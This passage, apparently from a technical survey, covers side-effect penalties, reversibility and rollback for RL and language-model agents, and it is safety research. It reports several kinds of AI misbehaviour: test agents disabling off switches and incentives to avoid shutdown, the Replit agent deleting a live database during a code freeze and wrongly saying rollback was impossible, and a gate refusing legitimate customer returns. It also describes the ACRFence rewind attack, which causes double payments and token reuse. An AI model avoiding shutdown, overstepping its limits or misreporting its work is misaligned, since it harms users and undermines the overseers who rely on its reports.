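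Checking a recoverability requirement also takes a model of the environment, which is often unavailable. Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* notes that agents in standard reinforcement learning don't know their environment well enough to judge whether an action is reversible. They can still learn rough estimates of reversibility from experience, which a penalty can use.

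Most of these penalties have the same form. At each step the agent receives

task reward − β · d(s; s′)

where s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state to compare it with, d measures the difference, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

### Relative reachability

The simplest choice of d is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. If the baseline is the starting state, this is a graded version of AG EF initial. But d reaches its maximum after one irreversible step, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more without increasing the penalty.

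Krakovna and colleagues' answer is to compare how many states the agent can still reach. The reachability of y from x is

R(x; y) = max E[γ^N]

where N is the number of steps from x to y, γ is a discount factor, and the maximum is over all policies. If γ is 1, R is the highest possible probability of ever reaching y. Relative reachability is the average loss over all the states in S, ignoring gains:

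d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

They tested this on a small grid where a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, and it can't be moved out again. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box sideways. It can push the box back from there, but it then ends up on the wrong side of the box, so neither push is fully reversible. On a scale where 0 means the box is in the corner and 1 is the best behaviour, the agent with the simple penalty scored 0 and the agent with the relative reachability penalty scored close to 1.

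### What the penalty charges in Model B

Suppose that the agent can choose every step in Model B and that doing nothing keeps the machine in W. The baseline is then W. The last column of the table uses a different measure, explained below.

| Current state | Relative reachability, γ = 1 | Relative reachability, γ = 0.9 | Loss in the value of "off" |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C1 | 0 | 0.106 | 0.171 |
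| R | 0 | 0.074 | 0.09 |
| C2 | 0.8 | 0.722 | 0.9 |
| O | 0.8 | 0.722 | 0 |

All five states are reachable from W, but only C2 is reachable from C2, so without discounting, the penalty for entering C2, the trap, is 4/5. The penalty for entering O, the "off" state, is also 4/5, because no other state is reachable from it. The penalty therefore treats shutdown itself as damage equal to the trap. Discounting changes both penalties to 0.722, so they remain equal.

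Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others. If O gets all the weight and γ is 0.9, each state has the value 0.9ⁿ, where n is the fewest steps to O. The values are 0.9 for W, 0.729 for C1 and 0 for C2, which gives the losses in the last column. Entering O now has zero loss. The measure also reflects that shutdown is three steps away from C1 instead of one. AG EF off doesn't capture this difference, since EF off still holds at C1.

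This repair requires the designer to name a target, and the penalty no longer protects anything else. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes the same difficulty in a chemical plant. If the penalty depends only on the mass of waste, the agent may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless waste. Changing β doesn't help, since the penalty contains no information about which waste is toxic.

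### Interference and offsetting

The choice of baseline affects behaviour as much as the choice of d. Using the starting state, the obvious baseline, penalises the agent for changes that other people cause. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent with this baseline takes it off the belt to avoid the penalty, a behaviour called interference. The same penalty might lead an agent to stop a user from permanently deleting their own files.

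The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. In that state the customer has eaten the sushi, so the agent has no reason to intervene. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent's task is to rescue it. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the agent incurs a penalty for as long as the vase is intact. With discounted relative reachability, the agent rescued the vase, collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, a behavior called offsetting.

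*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Under this baseline, an agent that rescues a vase is penalized once for the rescue, and putting the vase back no longer reduces the penalty. To catch delayed effects, the method also simulates the agent doing nothing afterward, both with and without the action.

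### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues also replaced the count of reachable states with a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, …, R_N. Each one stands for a goal that the agent might have had. Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect under R_i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

R(s, a) − λ · Σ|Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

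Spilling paint in a factory makes many goals harder to achieve, so it incurs a large penalty even if no auxiliary goal is about paint. In the tests, as few as five randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough.

The formula uses absolute change, so it penalizes the agent for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. Penalizing gains is meant to cover shutdown avoidance. If doing nothing would lead to the agent being switched off, an agent that avoids shutdown keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, and a penalty on losses alone would miss this.

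The tests used five small grids. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
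| Attainable utility preservation | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| – with starting state as baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| – with inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| – charging for losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests with the same baseline and absolute change, so the table is mainly evidence about those two design choices. The version that passed all five had a perfect model of its environment. A version that learned without a model disabled the off switch because it compared only single actions, and doing nothing for one step loses almost nothing if the agent can still disable the switch on the next.

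Penalizing absolute change does not always protect the off switch. Suppose the operator of Model B is about to turn the machine off, so the baseline is O. Let d be undiscounted relative reachability with absolute change. The penalty for staying in W is 4/5, because four states are reachable from W that are not reachable from O. The penalty for entering C2 is only 2/5, because O becomes unreachable and C2 becomes reachable. By this measure the trap, C2, is closer to shutdown than ordinary work in W is, because C2 and O are both dead ends. Richer models and other auxiliary goals may avoid this problem, but a designer has to check that they do.

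### Future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, derive a similar measure from the idea that side effects matter because somebody may want the agent to do something else afterwards. The agent receives an extra reward for the tasks it could still do:

r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σ_i F(i) · E[γ^(N_i(s))]

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and N_i(s) is the number of steps the agent needs to reach that task's goal. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. In the paper, every state is equally likely to be the next goal. If the only possible task were to reach "off", the expected value in the formula would be the 0.9ⁿ used for Model B.

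This reward encourages interference because the agent gains by keeping the sushi available for future tasks. To prevent that, the method adds a hypothetical second agent that has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. The real agent gets credit for a future task only once both agents have reached the goal, so N_i(s) becomes max(N_i(s), N_i(s′)), where s′ is the second agent's state.

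Krakovna and colleagues say an interference incentive exists if, when there is no task to do, some policy earns more extra reward than the baseline policy. Their modified reward never creates one in a deterministic world. The reward for a future task shrinks as the larger of the two agents' step counts grows. That larger count is never below the second agent's, so no policy can earn more on any future task than the baseline policy does. In a deterministic world, the modified reward also creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

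The proof doesn't extend to chance events. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a person will walk in and knock over a vase. The agent should leave the vase alone if the person is going to knock it over and avoid breaking it if they aren't, so the baseline has to match what the person was going to do. It is unclear how to compute that outside a simulator.

The table shows the average number of unwanted acts per run, counting interference in the sushi test and side effects in the others. In the last two tests, boxes stand between the agent and two or three coins.

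| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The second row shows the omelette problem. Collecting a coin is irreversible, so the agent loses its reward for reversibility whatever it does and has no reason to be careful with the boxes. The neural network made larger problems feasible but was less reliable than the exact calculation.

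### Replies to the objections about baselines

The 2020 paper rejects the stepwise baseline introduced by Turner and colleagues. For example, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. Once it is outside, the vase will break by default, so closing the door doesn't reduce its penalty. A baseline in which the agent does nothing from the start gives it a reason to close the door.

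That baseline brings offsetting back, and closing the door is an example of offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues reply that offsetting is bad only when it undoes the purpose of the task, and that the task reward should prevent this. If the agent earns reward for as long as the vase is intact, rather than just for lifting it off the belt, it has no reason to put the vase back on the belt.

Lindner and colleagues see three problems with this reply. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other side effects. Some tasks have no clear point of completion. And an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a new reason to prevent its own shutdown. The third problem is the most serious here, because it would weaken the shutdown option that the penalty is meant to preserve. Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal model to identify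 which changes are consequences of the task, and preventing the agent from undoing those but no others. This requires a causal model and, so far, a task with a definite goal.

Doing nothing can also be dangerous. On a winding road, a driver who does nothing crashes, so under the stepwise baseline an agent at the wheel gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would spill it anyway. Lindner and colleagues conclude that a baseline should be a safe policy, which is hard to design for tasks that need continuous control. Krakovna and colleagues had already argued in the 2020 paper that a baseline instead represents what happens by default, and that bad default outcomes are not the agent's doing. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise describes the baseline in this literature as a reference for measuring impact, not for judging performance. The 2020 argument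 is reasonable if the agent has never controlled the car, but weaker once the agent has taken over from a human driver, because the crash would then result from the handover.

Another problem arises when small actions have large, unpredictable effects. If any movement eventually changes the weather, every action counts as a large deviation, and the penalty either stops the agent from acting or is too weak to matter. Lindner and colleagues recommend comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two particular histories. They drew this idea from earlier work by Armstrong and Levinstein and believed nobody had yet implemented it.

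### Learning what is reversible

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, estimate reversibility without computing which states are reachable. They define the degree of reversibility φ(s, a) as the highest probability, over all policies, of returning to s after taking action a there. An action is reversible if this probability is 1. To estimate it, they train a neural network to predict which of two observations from the same run came first. If the network predicts the order with high probability, the change between the observations is probably hard to reverse, as when a vase is intact in one and broken in the other.

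For an agent following policy π, the estimate is the predicted probability that state s comes after the state that action a leads to. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that this is at least half the true probability that π returns to s. A low estimate therefore shows that π rarely returns to s, but the bound does not show that a return is likely when the estimate is high.

A low estimate also doesn't show that no other policy could reverse the action. If π takes every available action with probability above ρ, and some sequence of K actions reverses a, the estimate is at least ρᴷ/2. One position in the puzzle game Sokoban takes 17 moves to reverse. With ρ = 0.05, the guaranteed minimum is about 4 × 10⁻²³, which is too low to distinguish that position from a trap. If an agent's observations showed only "cut", it would learn one estimate for C1 and C2 together, the same mistake as merging them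 in an abstract model.

The paper uses its reversibility estimate in two ways. One method subtracts a penalty for actions that seem hard to reverse, but a large enough reward can outweigh that penalty. The other rejects any action whose estimate is below a threshold and picks again.

- With the penalty, an agent learned to balance a pole on a cart for the maximum 200 steps without any task reward. In Sokoban, adding the penalty to a standard agent led it to solve all 1,000 test levels consistently.
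- The filter was tested on the same pole with a limit of 50,000 steps. Random actions, once filtered, kept the pole up seemingly without end at suitable thresholds, although the network had trained on random runs averaging only 20 steps. Two standard learning agents reached at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps.
- On a grid with grass that turns brown when stepped on, an agent with the filter never damaged any grass during training, but it learned more slowly.

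The filter is closer to a requirement, but its threshold is a compromise, because irreversible actions get through if it is too low and the agent can't learn the task if it is too high. *Learning to Undo* criticises using one threshold for every situation. It also criticises drawing pairs of observations from a fixed time window, which can miss longer ways back. The paper's method estimates the chance of returning within K steps directly from experience, and applies a penalty only where a threshold is crossed.

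### Larger environments and language models

These early tests were tiny. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced more complex test environments and concluded that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation needed more research before they could be used in large, changing worlds. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then applied attainable utility preservation to four SafeLife tasks in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). A single randomly generated auxiliary goal was enough for the agent to do its task and avoid many side effects.

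Later work has not settled the design choices. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalizes only negative changes, the choice that led Turner and colleagues' agent to disable its off switch.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation to language models. Several weaker models score each action the main model is considering, and the penalty is the total difference between those scores and the scores of a cautious default action. The weight λ adjusts itself after each step:

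λ_new = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is the harm just observed, on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and η sets the speed of adjustment. Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm approaches α or less over time if the default action is harmless and the scores always distinguish other actions from it.

They tested the method on text adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI collection, in which people have labelled the ethical violations. In one game, the rate of avoidable violations was 21.5% without the penalty and 10.9% with a target of 10%, while the average game reward fell from 54 to 49. With a target of 5%, the rate was 6.2% and the reward 39.5.

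Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. Traps pose a similar problem even when entering them isn't rare, because the weight rises only after harm has occurred, when the machine can no longer get out.

Penalising harm directly can also make agents less helpful. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents did favours for one another that could damage the work of an absent team. A penalty reduced the share of risky favours that did damage from 43.9% to 24.1%, but agents granted fewer favours (70.5%, down from 77.5%).

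### Penalty or requirement

An agent will accept any penalty if the reward is large enough. In Model B, with the value of "off" as the measure and a stepwise baseline, entering C2 incurs a one-time penalty of 0.9β. If cutting the stop channel for good is worth 4 to the agent, β has to be above 4.44 to prevent it. Someone has to know that value in advance to set β, and the range of useful weights can be very narrow. Lindner and colleagues warn that a designer who starts with a high weight and lowers it step by step may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that is unsafe. AG EF off has no weight to set and allows no exceptions, however large the reward.

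The requirement, however, treats a one-step recovery and a million-step recovery alike. A penalty can distinguish them, but only over a limited range of lengths. With γ = 0.9, the penalty for moving from W to a state 50 steps from "off" is 0.895, almost as much as the 0.9 for the trap. With γ = 0.999, the penalty is 0.048 for the same move and 0.999 for the trap, but only 0.002 for entering C1. Adding a step limit to the requirement is often a simpler way to rule out slow recoveries.

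Enforcing a requirement instead of using a penalty can still cause interference. A supervisor that enforces AG EF data=original will forbid a user's permanent deletions if it controls them. The penalties also don't specify who must be able to bring about the recovery. Relative reachability and attainable utility both measure what the agent could achieve if it tried, so neither counts it as a loss if a machine shuts down only with the agent's consent.

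A designer can train an agent with a penalty and then test it against the requirement. In Model B, training with a large enough β should teach the agent never to step from W to C2. If the trained policy still takes that step, checking the policy and environment together will find the trap.

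## Undoing the actions of deployed agents

Before an agent edits a file, sends a message or spends money, the agent or its operator needs to know whether anyone could undo the action. Automated planning, the field that studies how programs find sequences of actions to reach a goal, has exact definitions of when an action is reversible.

### When an action is reversible

An action is reversible in a state s if some sequence of further actions leads from its result back to exactly s. In *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility*, Chrpa, Faber and Morak use the example of a truck on one-way roads. Driving from A to B is reversible only if the truck can return to A, perhaps through a third town, C.

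An action is uniformly reversible over a set of states if the same sequence of actions undoes it in all of them. For example, a truck's drive from town A to town B can be undone by driving from B through C to A, whatever the truck is carrying. If each town has room for only one truck, this route works only when C is free, so the drive is uniformly reversible over the states where C is free but no longer over every state.

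Uniformity matters a great deal for data. If a user can type anything, deleting the only copy of a file counts as plainly reversible, because some sequence of keystrokes would recreate it. This is the same loophole as in the undo formula. The deletion isn't uniformly reversible, because deleting a contract and deleting a shopping list with the same file name leave the same empty folder, and no single sequence of keystrokes recreates both. If an up-to-date backup exists, copying it back restores the file whatever it contained, so the deletion is uniformly reversible over the states that have such a backup.

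Many actions have several possible outcomes, and *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility*, by Med, Morak and colleagues, defines two kinds of reversibility for them. An action is weakly reversible if, after every outcome, some continuation leads back to s. This is an EF claim with s as the target. An action is strongly reversible if the agent has a policy that is sure to return to s, on the usual fairness assumption that an action repeated forever eventually has each of its possible outcomes.

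The table shows how hard it is to decide whether an action is reversible. The rows on weak and strong reversibility give 2025 results from Med and colleagues.

| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Deterministic action | PSPACE-complete |
| Weak reversibility, uniform or not | PSPACE-complete |
| Strong reversibility | EXPTIME-complete |
| Strong and uniform reversibility | at least as hard as EXPTIME, at most NEXPTIME |
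| Action schema, any condition on the states | undecidable |
| Action schema, fixed list of objects | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Action schema, uniform over all states | PSPACE-complete |

Checking AG EF off from a short description of a system is also PSPACE-complete. EXPTIME-complete problems are worse, because every program that solves one needs exponential time on some inputs. The exact difficulty of strong and uniform reversibility is still open. A policy picks its action from the current state alone, so if the ways back to two different states pass through a shared state, the policy takes the same action there regardless of which state it should return to. The task is therefore to find a policy that keeps all the ways back separate.

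An action schema is an action with blanks to fill in, such as "load package p into truck t". A software agent's tools have the same form ("delete file f"), so a result about a schema would cover every file at once. *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether a schema is reversible is undecidable in general, because an engineer may describe the relevant states with any sentence of first-order logic. With a fixed list of objects, the question becomes decidable but can need exponential memory. Requiring one undo recipe that works in every state lowers the complexity to PSPACE. Such a recipe can involve only facts that the action's precondition mentions, so a program searching for one can ignore all other facts.

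### Irreversible actions that are not traps

A machine with a single starting state satisfies the reset requirement, AG EF initial, exactly when every step it can take is weakly reversible, meaning that the step has a way back. If every step has a way back, the machine can return to the start from any reachable state by undoing one step at a time. Conversely, a machine that meets the reset requirement can get from any reachable state to any other through the start, so every step has a way back.

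For other targets, the requirement can hold even if some steps are irreversible. In Model A, the step from W to O is irreversible because no step leads out of O, but AG EF off still holds. In Model B, the steps from W to O and from W to C2 are both irreversible, but only C2 is a trap. A rule against irreversible steps would keep the machine out of C2, but it would also prevent anyone from turning the machine off.

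Whether an irreversible action creates a trap can depend on when the agent takes it. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which an agent must remove leaked passwords from the history of a code repository. To do so, it must permanently discard the old versions that contain them. However, some coworkers' unfinished work survives only in old versions that no branch points to any more. The agent can clean up safely if it first puts this work back on a branch; otherwise, it destroys the work permanently.

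The test before an action is therefore whether the target stays reachable from every state the action might lead to. A reversible action always passes, because somebody can undo it and then proceed as before. Checking only for reversibility is a safe shortcut, but it will also flag irreversible actions that leave the target reachable.

### What it costs to go back

An action may be reversible but too costly to undo. In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) give each action a cost and ask whether the agent can undo it within a budget k. The strong version requires a policy that always returns the agent to s, the state before the action, at a cost of at most k. The weak version requires only that, after every outcome, some path back to s costs at most k.

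In their example, every action a shopping agent takes has a cost of 1, except returning a delivered item, which has a cost of 10. Undoing "add to cart" always costs 1. Undoing an order that has already shipped requires a return, a new search and another "add to cart", for a total cost of 12 if all goes well. But the item may become unavailable before it reaches the cart, so the agent has to search again. This can happen any number of times, so placing an order has a weak budget of 12 and no strong budget. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask a person before taking any action that lacks an acceptable strong budget.

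The order has no strong budget only because reversibility requires restoring the exact earlier state, with the item in the cart. A customer who wants the money back needs only the return, so a budget of 10 is enough. It seems better to set the budget for reaching the state that matters than for restoring the earlier one.

They tested their method on 1,871 actions from 20 planning domains. It found at least a possible way back for 900 of them. Of these 900, 383 had a guaranteed way back at a bounded cost, and for another 506 the guaranteed way back it found had no limit on its cost. The method proved 158 actions irreversible in every state and could not classify the remaining 813. These are small, fully specified problems, so a tool for real agents would probably leave a larger share undecided.

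### Checkpoints

Few deployed agents have a model that a planner could search for a way to undo their actions, so engineers build undo mechanisms into the software instead. The simplest is a checkpoint, a saved copy of the state that the system can return to.

AgentRewind saves a checkpoint of the agent's context (the text the model is working from) and the files in its workspace each time the language model makes a decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the context and the files and adds the note to the context.

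Zhuang and colleagues tested this on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements that the final state must meet. They also removed one part of the system at a time. All the results in the table are for GPT-5.4.

| Version | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2 |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8 |
| Restores the context but not the files | 43.9 |
| Restores the files but not the context | 65.9 |
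| Restores both but adds no note | 51.2 |

Restoring only the context is much worse than never rewinding, presumably because the context then no longer matches the agent's files. Without the note, the agent may well repeat its mistake.

In a separate test, the researchers took 50 runs that had already failed and gave the agent another chance from the same point. The agent completed 30% of the tasks with rewinding and 8% without. In all these experiments, a checking program reported to the agent which requirement it had failed, but an agent on a real project may not get such clear feedback.

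One task shows why an exact copy matters. An agent had to preserve six deliberately malformed test files, but it ran a tool with the wrong setting and overwrote them. An agent that could not rewind made new malformed files, which behaved correctly but did not match the originals, so it failed. An agent that could only restart from the beginning got the originals back each time but lost its finished repairs, and it failed after 26 restarts. The agent with AgentRewind went back to the moment before it ran the tool and completed the task.

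Restoring an agent's own state is often not enough. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and judged that restoring the agent's state would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. An agent or a tool detected a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the faulty state. A language model did the annotation, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain.

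### Transactions and compensating actions

A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. Databases have long used transactions, and some agent systems copy the idea. *SAFEFLOW* (2025) logs every action with an identifier, a time and a status of "complete" or "incomplete". It also records the dependencies between steps so that it can roll back only the affected steps after a failure.

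*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that repairs faults in cloud services without human help. Separate agents detect a fault, diagnose it and try to fix it, and a state machine controls which of them acts when. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system's undo works. Each attempted repair is a transaction of limited size that begins with a checkpoint. An undo agent keeps a stack of the actions taken, and the system keeps or reverses the changes depending on a measure of the problem's severity. On benchmark tests, the system outperformed earlier agents for the same job by a factor of at least 1.5. The undo depends on how well each action on the stack can be reversed, and the setting is unusually favourable because a cloud operator controls most of the systems involved.

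An agent has much less control over a system that belongs to somebody else. Once a bank has processed a payment, the agent can't undo it by restoring the bank's database, so it needs a compensating action, such as a refund. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, a long job split into steps that each have a compensating action. If the fourth step fails, the system compensates for the third, second and first, in that order.

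A compensating action, such as refunding a payment, rarely restores the earlier state. The payment and the refund both stay on record, and somebody may have charged a fee. An engineer who relies on compensation should therefore choose a target state that compensating actions can reach, such as "the customer has the money back, less the fee".

The engineer should also model when the compensating action is available. If a shop accepts returns for 30 days, EF refunded becomes false on day 31 for a purchase that hasn't been returned. AG EF refunded therefore fails, even though every purchase was refundable when the agent made it.

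Some actions have no compensating action. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of recovery in agents that use tools, labels tagging a software release as reversible, an international wire transfer as open to compensation, and an urgent page to an on-call engineer as irreversible.

### The output commit problem

Restoring a checkpoint does not recall a payment or an email that has already left the machine. Researchers in fault tolerance call this the output commit problem. In a transition system, the state includes the bank's records as well as the agent's memory, so a restore leads to a state where the bank has recorded the payment but the agent has no memory of it. If an engineer models the restore as a return to the whole earlier state, the model contains a step that the real system cannot take, and AG EF may be true only because of that step.

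The standard remedy is to make requests idempotent, so that sending one twice has the same effect as sending it once. Usually the sender attaches a unique reference, and the server ignores a second request with the same reference. *AstronOS* (2026), a runtime for long agent tasks, keeps its own records consistent by accepting each change in full or not at all, but leaves effects on outside tools to idempotency, compensation or a separate recoverable workflow.

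*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this remedy can fail for language models. A user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent generates a reference and makes the payment. It then calls a receipt service that Bob controls, which returns a malformed reply and crashes the agent. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the payment, and the agent generates a different reference and pays again. The bank treats this as a new payment, so Bob receives $1,000. Ordinary programs avoid this by repeating exactly the same request, but a language model writes the request again from scratch.

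In their experiment with a simulated bank, the agent paid twice in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. The trials show that the problem is real, but not how common it is in practice. They also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found reports of similar problems in all of them. None ensured that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

A restore can also bring back a permission that somebody has already used. In another of their attacks, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data with a single-use token. After the deletion, a dishonest employee rewinds the agent to the moment it received the token and tells it to delete a different customer's data. Both attempts succeeded when the server checked only that the token was authentic. A server that kept a list of used tokens refused every attempt.

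Zheng and colleagues propose a layer between the agent and its tools that records every irreversible call. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new call with the record. If the call means the same as an earlier one, the layer would return the old answer without acting again. If it differs in substance, for example in the recipient, the layer would block it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the work. They have not yet built this defence, and the second model could make mistakes. A simpler remedy for some of the risk is to have the software around the model create the payment reference before the checkpoint and attach it to the request, so that the bank can recognise a repeated request.

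AgentRewind has the same limit, since it restores only the workspace files. It doesn't repeat the outside calls that the agent made before the chosen checkpoint, because it reads their results from its log. But it doesn't undo the effects of calls made after the checkpoint, and the agent may make those calls again.

### Gates before irreversible steps

If an action can't be undone, the remaining protection is to block it beforehand, as POLAR does. For each tool that changes something, a person records in advance whether another tool reverses the change exactly, reverses it under some condition, compensates for it at a loss, or does none of these. When the agent proposes an action, POLAR searches for a sequence of steps that would undo it and scores the sequence from 0 to 1. The sequence gets the score of its weakest step, so one irreversible step brings it to 0. POLAR refuses any action that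 scores below 0.80 or has no undo sequence.

Kang and colleagues tested the gate with six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with 150 runs for each combination of model and business. The gate raised the average task score, measured from 0 to 1, in 8 of the 18 combinations. The four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on the airline tasks. The stronger models mostly did worse with the gate. One of them, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on the shop tasks.

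The gate plausibly caused the losses in the shop by refusing actions that customers may legitimately request. Returns and exchanges of delivered goods were among the actions it refused most often. A return is also the compensating action for a purchase, so by refusing returns as irreversible, the gate blocked a way to reverse purchases, just as a rule against irreversible steps in Model B would block shutdown.

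It is also unclear whether the gains on the airline tasks come from the analysis of reversibility. One version of the gate recognised only exact inverses. The airline tasks have none, so this version blocked almost every action that would change anything. One model still gained about as much with it (0.087) as with the full version (0.080). The score measures completed tasks, so neither figure shows how much harm the gate prevented.

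A gate that checks whether the chosen target stays reachable would avoid some of these refusals. It would let a customer return a parcel but would still stop an agent from deleting the only copy of the order records. Somebody would have to name the targets for each deployment, which is more work than labelling each tool once.

### How many systems can roll back

Most published work on long-running agents doesn't address rollback. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. Only 27 described any way to roll back, and none reported how often recovery succeeded after the stored information was corrupted, or what resources it required. By comparison, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information.

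The 27 cover three different abilities: reverting something the agent has stored, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world. Ding and colleagues think 27 is almost certainly too high a count for the third, which is the hardest. They do not claim to have covered the whole field, but many of their searches specifically targeted rollback and related topics, so the shortage is unlikely to be a result of how they searched.

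### A deleted production database

Fortune reported in July 2025 that a coding agent made by Replit had deleted the live database of an application that the investor Jason Lemkin was building with it. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which barred the agent from making changes. He wrote on X that the agent had said a rollback was impossible, but that the rollback then worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

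The agent violated the freeze, which required that no step change the live data while it lasted. Lemkin had imposed the freeze only by instructing the agent, so the agent could still change the data. Separating the databases prevents this, provided that the agent has no other access to the live one.

The undo requirement apparently held, because the platform could still restore the data. But the agent's answer gave Lemkin good reason to think it couldn't, and an owner who believes a rollback is impossible may never try it. To find out what they can restore, operators should therefore use a source other than the agent that did the damage.

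### Recovery drills

The most direct evidence comes from a drill, in which the operator deliberately interrupts the agent and then tries to recover. *UndoBench* stops each task after the agent's request has taken effect but before the agent receives confirmation. The agent then can't tell from its own records whether a payment, for example, went through. It may pay twice if it tries again, or leave the job half done if it gives up. A drill that interrupts the agent only between finished tasks would miss this problem.

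A recovery drill should end with a check of the restored system, because a restore command can report success even when it brings back an empty or outdated database. The drill should also use only the people and permissions that would be available in a real emergency. If recovery requires the agent's own password, a successful drill is little evidence that the operator could recover after the agent had changed it.

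Successful drills put an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose an operator runs 300 drills in situations sampled at random from those the agent meets, and all of them succeed. If the true failure rate were 1%, the probability of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The operator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, if all n drills succeed, the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n.

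This works only if the drills are independent. *UndoBench* runs 12 different workflows with 20 random seeds each, for a total of 240 runs. Recovering in all 240 would not show that an agent's failure rate on new workflows is below 3/240, or 1.25%, because the runs cover only 12 workflows. Even if those 12 were a random sample of the operator's own workflows, a failure rate as high as about 22% would still be possible after 12 successes.

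The bound also covers only the distribution that the drills came from. A trap that occurs in one session in 10,000 has about a 3% chance of appearing in 300 random drills, yet an agent that runs a million sessions will encounter it about 100 times. If every drill starts with a healthy disk and a current backup, the results don't apply to an agent that has filled the disk or deleted the backup. Operators can test such cases only by setting them up on purpose, so someone must first think of them or find them by searching a model.
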